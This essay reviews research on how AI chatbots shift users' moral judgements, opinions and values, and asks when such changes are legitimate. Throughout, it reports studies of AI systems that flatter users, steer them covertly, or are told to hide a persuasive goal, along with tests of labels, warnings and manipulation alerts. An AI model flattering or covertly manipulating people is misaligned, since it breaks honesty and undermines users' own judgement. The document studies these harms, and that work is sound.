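The experiments measured participants' moral judgements about their own conduct, and nothing suggests that they came to care less about their friends and families. But the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A chatbot that praised the ambition of the woman with the job offer might likewise leave out her partner's view of the move.

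Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. The Decoder reports that the effect was just as strong when the AI wrote in a neutral, machine-like tone or when people knew that an AI had written the answer. Dan Jurafsky, who helped lead the research, told Fortune that flattery affects even users who recognise it.

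The rates for distorted value judgements in the Claude study would include little of this. The classifier's instructions excluded cases in which the AI only endorses a view the user already holds, on the grounds that the judgement is still the user's own. That rule is sensible for detecting delegation, but it means the one-in-190 figure mostly leaves out people whom the AI influenced by making them more certain, such as someone who arrives unsure whether to apologise and leaves certain that they need not.

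### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also let AI word their opinions, and this can change those opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, the first large experiment on this, from the time of GPT-3, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant appeared in their posts and in their answers to a survey afterwards.

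Several of the same researchers later studied more divisive issues, such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. As participants typed, an AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, always favouring the same side of the issue. Participants' opinions moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. The final version of the paper was published in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

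*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from Particle.news, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effect of a nine-minute conversation with a persuasive chatbot in the British experiments, although the two studies measured opinions differently. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* quotes Williams-Ceci as noting that Gmail, Google Docs and social media already offer suggestions of this kind. An assistant built into an email program is present whenever users write about something that matters to them, whereas Kalla's chatbot depended on a subject coming up.

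According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers attribute the effect to users writing the biased view themselves. Psychologists have long found that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone who has just written a paragraph against the death penalty and then answers a survey about it may treat the paragraph as evidence of their own opinion. They would not treat a leaflet that way, because they know somebody else wrote it. This explanation fits the finding that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. It also fits the experiment by Arieli and colleagues, in which students who had written an essay in favour of helping others still rated that value higher four weeks later.

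But Particle.news reports that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. If so, they can't simply have been inferring their opinions from AI text they had accepted. The suggestions might have raised points that people then addressed in their own words, or just reading the suggestions might have been enough to change their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed account of how an assistant brings new ideas into a person's writing.

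These experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they do not show a lasting change or a change in values. But they suggest that delegation and persuasion are less separate than they first appear. Suppose the woman lets an assistant finish her sentences in a long email to her partner about the move. She may later read the email as a record of what she felt. If the assistant wrote the whole email, she would be more likely to notice that something was wrong. Some Claude users who sent complete scripts to partners or relatives regretted it at once, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me".

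### Growing attached to the adviser

People may consult an AI more readily if they are fond of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and a second group of 1,506 talk to it only once. The researchers made the AI warmer or colder by adding or subtracting varying amounts of a pattern in the model's internal activity. At the warm end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the friendship. At the cold end, it was formal and distant.

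At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, increased over the month, and faster with the warm versions, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

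Warmth also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost 6 points, but a single conversation did not raise it. This is a small change in what people want, and it would count in the system's favour if a company were measuring use. But the month of conversations did not detectably improve emotional or social health, and in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal advice improved people's long-run well-being no more than talk about hobbies did.

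The measure most relevant to delegated judgement is reliance, which covered wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it had given. Warmth increased reliance by only 2.7 points. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those assigned to discuss politics, and the gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People may therefore grow more used to consulting an AI about their lives even if it shows little warmth.

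Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, because people found the warmest ones off-putting. Kirk and colleagues placed 100 existing models on the same scale and found that the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment.

### Priests, friends and doctors

People have always taken moral questions to others. A Catholic who asks her priest about a troubled marriage has not given up her values, since they are why she went to a priest. The woman with the job offer may likewise want to check her reasoning or hear an opinion from outside the family. On this view, much of what the Claude study counts as potential harm is ordinary advice-seeking by people who care about acting well.

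Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The doctor therefore has the power to override the patient's wishes, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves, and medical training teaches doctors to respect those wishes. They also suggest that users' high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They don't treat every lost skill as a loss of control, since a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to get where he wants to go.

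The comparison with GPS holds only if the adviser shares the user's goals. A Catholic knows roughly what her Church teaches and can choose another adviser if she disagrees. In the trolley experiments, many people followed whichever of ChatGPT's contradictory answers they saw. Accepting an answer doesn't express someone's values if they would have accepted the opposite answer too. But unlike the Catholic, the participants had not chosen their adviser.

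To choose advisers well, people also need to be able to tell a good one from a flatterer. People tend to trust a friend's advice less if that friend agrees with everything. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI that took people's side gained their trust, even though they had just become less willing to apologise.

A person who uses advice to serve their own values will sometimes reject it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated moderate or severe for distorted value judgements, users rarely objected to Claude's verdict. Some of them may have done the opposite afterwards, which the transcripts would not show.

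## What makes a person harder to move?

People differ greatly in how readily they follow an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz. Some people gave the answer it argued for only 10% of the time, and others gave it every time. The differences might come from the people themselves, from what they know about the AI, or from practice in dealing with it.

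Being hard to move helps only if a person is discerning, resisting false claims while accepting true ones. Someone who resists both is merely distrustful and loses good advice along with the bad. If nine in ten of a chatbot's suggestions are good, and a warning makes a user half as likely to follow any of them, the user loses nine good suggestions for every bad one the warning blocks. The warning is then worthwhile only if the bad suggestions are much more harmful than the good ones are helpful.

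### Trust, knowledge and humility

People who trust AI more tend to move further, but the difference is modest. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments, with 2,594 people, in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Each extra point on the scale of trust in AI went with a further drop in belief of about two points, but even people with well below average trust moved by 10.7 points. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that steered them at scripted moments. The correlation between trusting AI and following its lead was 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable link between trust and being persuaded among 274 people.

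Maynard expected people to stay on guard about subjects they know well, but there is little evidence of this so far. In *Just the Facts*, people who had already met the counterarguments to their conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as people who had not. Those counterarguments were sound, so being persuaded by them was hardly a weakness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It reports four experiments in which an adviser argued for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Expertise in the subject did not predict who resisted. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted best.

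An AI that argued for the truth was more persuasive than one that argued for a falsehood only when people were already very confident of their first answer. Confidence seems to have made people more selective, perhaps because those who were confident and right often had reasons to weigh against the AI's. People who were unsure were about as easy to mislead as to correct, and the woman with the job offer is in this group, since she would not have asked if she were sure.

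*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own views may be wrong, were more sceptical of bad health advice from an AI. Humility might have been expected to make them easier to persuade. In the study, each of 99 Polish students read a dialogue in which an AI gave advice about exercise and mental health. One version was accurate, one made dubious claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one claimed that the muscles' electromagnetic fields realign the nerves. Humbler students found the two bad versions less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility had almost no relation to how credible students found the accurate one (−0.04).

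That is what discernment would look like, but with 33 students per version, the three correlations are too imprecise to show that humility worked differently on good and bad advice. The students were also rating somebody else's conversation, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Humility may also help less with values. A humble person can check a claim about muscles against biology, but someone who suspects that their own values are mistaken has nothing similar to check them against, and might take a bad argument for changing them too seriously.

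### Telling people that it is an AI

Governments have mostly tried to protect people with labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a label on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI wrote the argument, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point compared with no label. Prior knowledge of the policy and experience with AI did not change this result, although older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

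Gallegos and colleagues measured how much political content changed people's views, and they note that people's ratings of such content do not necessarily match that change. Some earlier studies seemed to show that AI labels make people harder to persuade, but the experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) relied on ratings. People in it judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label.

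AI labels might have a different effect in a conversation than on a page of text. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels on a chatbot with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, just before the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign and was instructed to hide its goal. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 when a prominent banner identified it as AI.

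A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. They moved by only 6.3 points.

### Telling people what it is trying to do

Much vaguer warnings have also worked in other trials. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, report a preregistered trial with 2,144 Americans, run in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in a short conversation. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. This warning cut persuasion by 23%. The strongest version, which added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,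 and a photograph of him with a politician from that party, cut it by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%).

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), Orchinik and Rand tested warnings a few sentences long that mentioned no party. The warnings said that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the AI would argue made no clear difference.

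The table shows what each measure would do to someone whom an AI would otherwise have moved by 10 points.

| What people learned | Reduction in persuasion | Points left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI wrote the text or was talking to them | None detected | 10 |
| That ChatGPT leans towards the other party, with details about Altman | 28% (16–40%) | 7.2 (6.0–8.4) |
| That AI can have motives and be selective | 46% (33–58%) | 5.4 (4.2–6.7) |
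| The chatbot's actual instructions | About 50% | About 5 |

The rows come from different topics, models and countries, so small differences between them mean little. Orchinik and Rand's percentage is probably too low, because their AI nearly always argued against a person's starting position. Some of the change they measured was therefore drift back towards the middle of the scale, which no warning could prevent. But their warnings reduced the change by only about two points out of 100, because the AI had not moved people very far.

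Even the best of these warnings removed only about half the effect. People who had just read a chatbot's instructions to persuade them secretly still moved six points in the direction the instructions specified.

### Why a motive matters more than an origin

The simplest reason the label failed is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

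People also can't tell from an AI label which way the advice is likely to be wrong, as Mercier's poker player can with his brother's advice. If they learn that the AI has been instructed to win support for a policy, they can look for what it has left out. Compared with people who saw nothing, those who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

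General warnings do not always work. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned another group that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts, and this had no effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning roughly halved persuasion. The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a fault that companies try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand told people that somebody might be using the AI to change their minds. If the wording is the reason, people discount an adviser more when they think it is being used to persuade them than when they think it makes honest mistakes. But the two studies differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the two wordings in the same study.

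The warnings seem to protect most kinds of people about equally. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial, the effect did not detectably vary with how strongly people supported their party, how much they trusted AI or how much they said they knew about the topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that opponents of a policy argued back more than supporters did, but seeing the instructions did not protect opponents any better than supporters.

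But warnings did not help users of biased writing assistants. Users have little to dispute when an assistant suggests how to end their sentence, whereas someone who knows that a chatbot is working for a campaign can dispute its arguments.

### Do warned people also resist the truth?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial shows the downside of a warning most clearly, because ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the view of most economists. Among people who saw no warning, 34% completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. By the economists' standard, the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. Warned participants wrote more and argued harder, so they had not simply stopped listening. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

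By contrast, the earlier paper *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not make its arguments against conspiracy theories detectably less persuasive. Good evidence may therefore stay more persuasive after a warning about persuasion than after a warning that the speaker belongs to the other side. The second warning invites people to defend their party, which they can do whatever the evidence is.

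Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered trust in AI generally by less than one point out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. They infer that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them suspicious of everything. But a person can still trust AI in general while discounting everything a particular chatbot says, whether true or false. They did not test the warning on an AI that was trying to help, and they leave that to later research.

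A warning about motives also works only if there is a motive to disclose. If the firm that wanted to hire the woman ran her assistant, she could be told so in an on-screen notice, and she would know to ask what the assistant had left out about her partner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice is only as honest as whoever writes it, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. But if a chatbot emphasizes salaries because of its training data, there is no instruction to disclose, and the company may not know about the slant. Orchinik and Rand's warning would still apply because it mentions selective emphasis.

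### Alerts during the conversation

People may forget a warning given at the start, so some researchers have tried pointing out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky choices when they asked about managing money. For about half of them, flags began to appear on manipulative replies after the AI's third message. Users could open a flag to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. People without the flags moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 3.3 points for people with the flags, a reduction of 78%.

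This is the largest protective effect in any of these studies, but the interface relied on reading the AI's own plan for each reply, which no real user would have. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The study also had no honest adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people who got used to flags would still have listened to good advice.

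Most users with flags did not confront the AI about its motives, and fewer than 5% of messages contained such a challenge. They were more likely to attack its reasoning, or to say its advice did not fit their own situation or values, which they did in 12% of their messages. People who still know what they care about can give that last reply even if they haven't noticed any manipulation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a detector that worked from the conversation itself and found a smaller effect. People who received no help followed the AI's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who received a brief alert at the moment of steering. Explaining the tactics in advance did not significantly help, and neither did alerts that required a written response. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

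Four in five participants never reported a manipulative message, even among those who received alerts. Flattery was among the hardest tactics to notice. People reported 4% of the flattering messages and followed the steering in 77% of those cases. People who were good at spotting misinformation reported more of the manipulation but gave in to it about as often as anyone else. Teaching people to recognise manipulation may therefore protect them less than one would hope, and people can apparently resist some manipulation without recognising it.

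### Disapproval doesn't keep people away

People might also protect themselves by refusing to talk to persuasive chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to contact them about an issue they cared about. The campaign would use either a person or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade them.

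People in both countries thought it less acceptable for a campaign to use a chatbot, by just over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were comparatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

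Disapproval may restrain campaigns more than it protects the people they contact. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's later experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign, whereas those who saw only the AI label did not. An organisation that expects voters to find out how it instructed its chatbot has a reason not to use one this way. That deterrent doesn't protect people from an assistant they don't think of as campaigning.

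### Practice, with and without the answers

Fan and colleagues tried to make people harder to persuade by having them play the part of a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that would earn a reward, which showed them how a model learns to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or promoted a particular hotel.

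Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would reduce an even chance of giving in to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and persuasion fell for the charity as well as for the attempted swindle, which looks more like general caution than an ability to tell the two apart. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the swindler than the control group, but these groups were small and included only people who had already agreed to pay.

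Ordinary use also gives people practice. People taking Liu and colleagues' quiz became more discerning in a single sitting. Claude began about 13 percentage points more persuasive than human persuaders who were paid to succeed, but it lost about one point with each further question, which would leave a lead of roughly four points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, lost 0.8 points per question, while the human persuaders did not become less persuasive. Over the whole quiz, Claude's persuasiveness fell by about 14 points when it argued for wrong answers and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones.

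Jones and colleagues' later experiments suggest that this learning depends on finding out when the AI is wrong. Participants had five conversations with an adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they did not see the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw the adviser's mistakes.

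The two studies' results are compatible if people in Liu and colleagues' quiz could catch some of Claude's errors themselves. After staying sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, people followed Claude less on later questions. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students in a preliminary test had answered correctly 47% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so their participants had little knowledge to check the adviser against.

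A question about values is more like the second case. When the woman looks for a flat, she will find out whether a chatbot was right about rents, and she can adjust how much she trusts it on such things. But nobody will show her how much her partner should have counted in the decision to move. If she looks back in five years, she will judge the advice by the values she holds then, which the advice may have helped to form.

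## When is a change of values a loss?

Suppose Ruth and Colin both eat meat without much thought, and each then talks to an AI. Ruth asks hers how farmers keep hens. She checks some of the answers, argues about them with a cousin who farms, leaves the subject alone for a month and then gives up meat. Colin only wants recipes, but his assistant mentions slaughterhouses every time he asks for one, tells him kind people stop eating meat, and presses hardest late in the evening. After half a year he gives in. Both now also give more weight to animals when they buy shoes and when they vote, so their values have changed along with their diets.

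If Mercier is right, wearing people down rarely works, but suppose it worked on Colin. Many people would object to what happened to him but not to what happened to Ruth, whatever they think about meat. Both arrived at the same values by talking to an AI, so the objection must be to something else.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, began an argument that makes this a question for anyone who designs AI systems:

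1. People's values are malleable. They change over a lifetime, and at any time some of them are uncertain or unfinished.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect which changes people go through, and this power will grow.

Therefore, designers should avoid systems that cause illegitimate changes, and also systems that prevent legitimate ones.

One critic replied that only people's secondary aims change, and that nobody should want their deepest values to change. On this view, Ruth always cared about suffering and has just learned that hens suffer. That may well be true. But the critic also granted that real people are too muddled to have fixed deepest values, or to tell which of their values those are. The distinction would therefore not help Ruth much in deciding which changes to allow.

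Ammann judges whether a change of values is "legitimate" by the process that produced it, much as people may call a government legitimate because of how it took office, whatever they think of its policies. She avoids judging the new values themselves, because anyone who did so would have to rely on values, which are what the change has altered.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he enjoys it as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system offers, which happens to include many jazz videos. Ammann judges each change by how far the person determined it themselves, including whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this criterion,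 Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the system selected them to serve a company's commercial interests.

Ruth is like Daniel. Colin was freer than Elsa because he could have switched to another assistant, but he did not choose the subject or the timing, and refusing took effort every evening. Sharma and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of Claude. Their classifier was not supposed to count a conversation as distorting a person's values if Claude helped the person put into words values they already held, or corrected a factual mistake behind a moral view.

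The criterion has gaps. Ammann calls it a starting point and has not yet tested it on parenting and education. Children have little control over what forms their values, yet few people think ordinary parents wrong them. Another critic argued that someone might reasonably accept a change they could not stop once it began, if they would approve of it both now and later. The critic's example was crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of this and admits that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She would rather lose such benefits than risk something much worse.

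People also find it hard to tell how far they themselves determined a change in their values. If Ruth's AI had chosen which facts about hens she came across, she would still have checked, argued and decided, and it would have felt the same to her. Most participants in the trolley experiments likewise underestimated ChatGPT's influence. To apply the criterion to Ruth, somebody would have to look at what the AI left out.

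### When the change produces its own approval

Two years later, Colin thinks eating meat is cruel, and he is grateful that the assistant didn't give up on him.

His gratitude is poor evidence that the change was good, because it comes from the values the assistant gave him. If the assistant had worn him down until he despised vegetarians, he would probably be grateful for that too. By Ammann's criterion, whether the change was legitimate depends on how much say he had at the time, and his approval is no evidence of that.

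Philosophers of autonomy have met the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin argued in his early work that a man can identify fully with his motives and still lack autonomy, if other people produced that identification in a way that stops us from regarding it as his own choice. Dworkin later emphasized instead whether a person can change their preferences after reflecting without compulsion. By that standard, if Colin gets away from the assistant, hears the case for eating meat from people who believe it, and could change his mind but doesn't, his new values may be as much his own as Ruth's are hers, even though the assistant's methods were wrong.

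### Asking the earlier self or the later one

Other standards depend on who would approve of the change, and they can conflict. For example, an eighteenth-century slave owner has sworn never to listen to abolitionists, but he picks up one of their pamphlets out of curiosity, reads to the end, and frees the people he has enslaved. He would have disapproved of this change before reading the pamphlet but approves of it now.

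| Standard | Ruth | Colin | Slave owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person largely determined the change | Passes | Mostly fails | Passes |
| They would have approved beforehand | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| They approve afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Open discussion would have moved people the same way | Perhaps | Perhaps | Depends on who takes part |

Asking whether the earlier self would have approved the change protects Colin, who would have told the assistant to stick to recipes, but it would also have left the slave owner as he was. A system that serves only its user's original preferences has the same fault. The standard works better if the earlier self approves a process instead of a result. Before she read about hens, Ruth might not have agreed to become a vegetarian, but she would have agreed to change her mind if she met good enough reasons. The slave owner would not have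 agreed to change his mind even for good reasons.

Some changes are also hard to judge in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can still pursue such a change rationally. Like Daniel with jazz, they may have a partial sense of something valuable and act on it before they can fully explain why.

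Asking the later self goes wrong in the opposite way, because the later self approves of Colin's change as well as Ruth's. Parents illustrate why later approval misleads. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on what parents tell her, but considers the objection that their testimony is unreliable. Parents are glad that their children exist, and may take this as a sign that they chose well. But a mother can reasonably be glad that her daughter exists even if her own life would have gone better without children. Harman's earlier paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning (2009) concerns the same step, from expecting to be glad of a choice to thinking one should make it.

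One could also give both selves a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes how he thought about adopting a child. He treated himself as a group made up of his selves before and after the adoption, which had different values, and asked what that group should choose. This is sensible for a would-be parent, but it could reward manipulation unless the later self's vote counts for less when somebody else has shaped that self. Suppose every adult year has equal weight and an AI changes a man's values at 30. If he lives to 80, his new values get 50 years of votes and his old ones get 12. In the ten-session example, the nine later sessions outweighed the first in the same way.

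### What people conclude when they deliberate

One could ask what a group of people would conclude if they had time, balanced information and opponents to argue with, instead of asking either version of a person. Deliberative polling, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, is a way to find out. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about some policies and give them vetted briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts, after which the organisers survey them again.

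*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023, as a standard for AI's influence on opinion. In the study, 4,088 Americans answered questions about some of the polls' 65 proposals before and after a chat of about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the policies, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers then checked whether the same proposals gained or lost support after the chats as in the polls.

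On the whole they were. The association was positive both for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and for proposals about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). Chance alone would produce an association that strong only once or twice in a hundred tries. There was no sign of an association among people who had talked about travel. The six models barely differed in their effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

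This is evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots push people's politics in directions they would never take after a fair discussion. It does not show that the chats worked like a fair discussion. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, but they compare the directions in which opinions moved, and a bad process can move people in the same direction as a good one. If a deliberative poll on farming made citizens more concerned about animals, Ruth and Colin would both match it. The researchers accept that an AI may change minds very differently from a poll, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

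One result suggests that the processes did differ. The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chats left the gap between them essentially unchanged. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not clearly more than in the travel group, whereas in the polls they had become less spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbot flattered people. A chatbot may just agree with someone who, in a deliberative poll, would have to face people who disagree.

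An association across 65 proposals can also hide a few bad cases. A company's model could match the polls on 60 of them and push people the other way on the five that affect its profits, and the overall association might still be positive. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend looking closely at any large difference, especially one that benefits the model's maker. More than half of the proposals in *DeliberationBench* concern chatbots themselves, such as whether they should be as humanlike as possible, and a chatbot's maker has an obvious interest in these.

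All 65 questions are about policy, so the results provide little evidence about values. The polls are also open to criticism as a standard, because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefings, and participants bring the assumptions of their time. A random sample of voters in a slave-owning society might have deliberated carefully and still chosen to keep slavery, especially if enslaved people could not take part.

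### An AI that keeps people as they are

The example of the slave owner shows that a person can also be worse off for keeping their values. Ammann therefore treats preventing legitimate change as a harm too. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, that people have often been wrong about what matters and so should protect their ability to discover further mistakes.

An AI could weaken that ability without arguing for anything. Ammann adapts an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who points out that people who put a value into explicit terms, such as a grade or a daily step count, start to notice only what it measures. A university that judges students by their grades may stop noticing curiosity, and so have no chance to discover that it mattered. A human who reads job applications might come across an odd candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong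 thing, but an AI that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria would discard that candidate. If a man asks an assistant to suggest a hobby, and it picks the one that best fits what he already likes, he will probably enjoy it, but he may never develop other tastes.

Flattery might have a similar effect, by making people more certain of their starting views. The evidence on this is divided. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then discussed the task with an AI before deciding, while others decided without one. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery lacked this comparison. The AI did flatter people, and it gave them 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people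 who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to drive people apart.

A version told to be more flattering brought people together less, but it still did not drive them apart, probably because even a flattering AI mentions things people had not thought of. When it doesn't, the outcome can be worse. In the experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and an ordinary chatbot behaved just like one told to confirm their guesses. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule kept seeing numbers they did not expect. Those who used the chatbots never had to see such numbers, and they could become very sure of a guess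 on little evidence.

Both experiments involved short tasks and measured choices or beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked at what might happen over a longer period to a whole population. In their mathematical model, many users consult one AI, which in turn learns from what they say. Each user takes the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinion coming back to them. The group becomes certain of something false if

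number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving the other's view as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. The model leaves out a good deal, including people who talk to each other, and it assumes that there is a true answer, which not everyone would grant about values.

Qiu and colleagues also examined a year of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, and found that it turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model was released. But over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It is also possible that people write to a chatbot about fewer moral subjects but hold values as varied as before.

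### Parents who could shut everything out

Nobody in these examples tries to stop values from changing, but Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes people who would. He assumes that the obvious disasters do not happen: AI systems do as people ask, no one seizes power, everybody has enough to live on, and governments keep roughly today's rules on how far families may shut out the outside world.

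In that future, he expects the outside world to become frightening. AI could produce entertainment that is far harder to resist, and spread new social movements faster than people can respond. It could also make it cheap to study any individual and learn how to manipulate them, as swindlers now do only with the very rich. He thinks religious parents who wanted to shield their children would be right about the danger.

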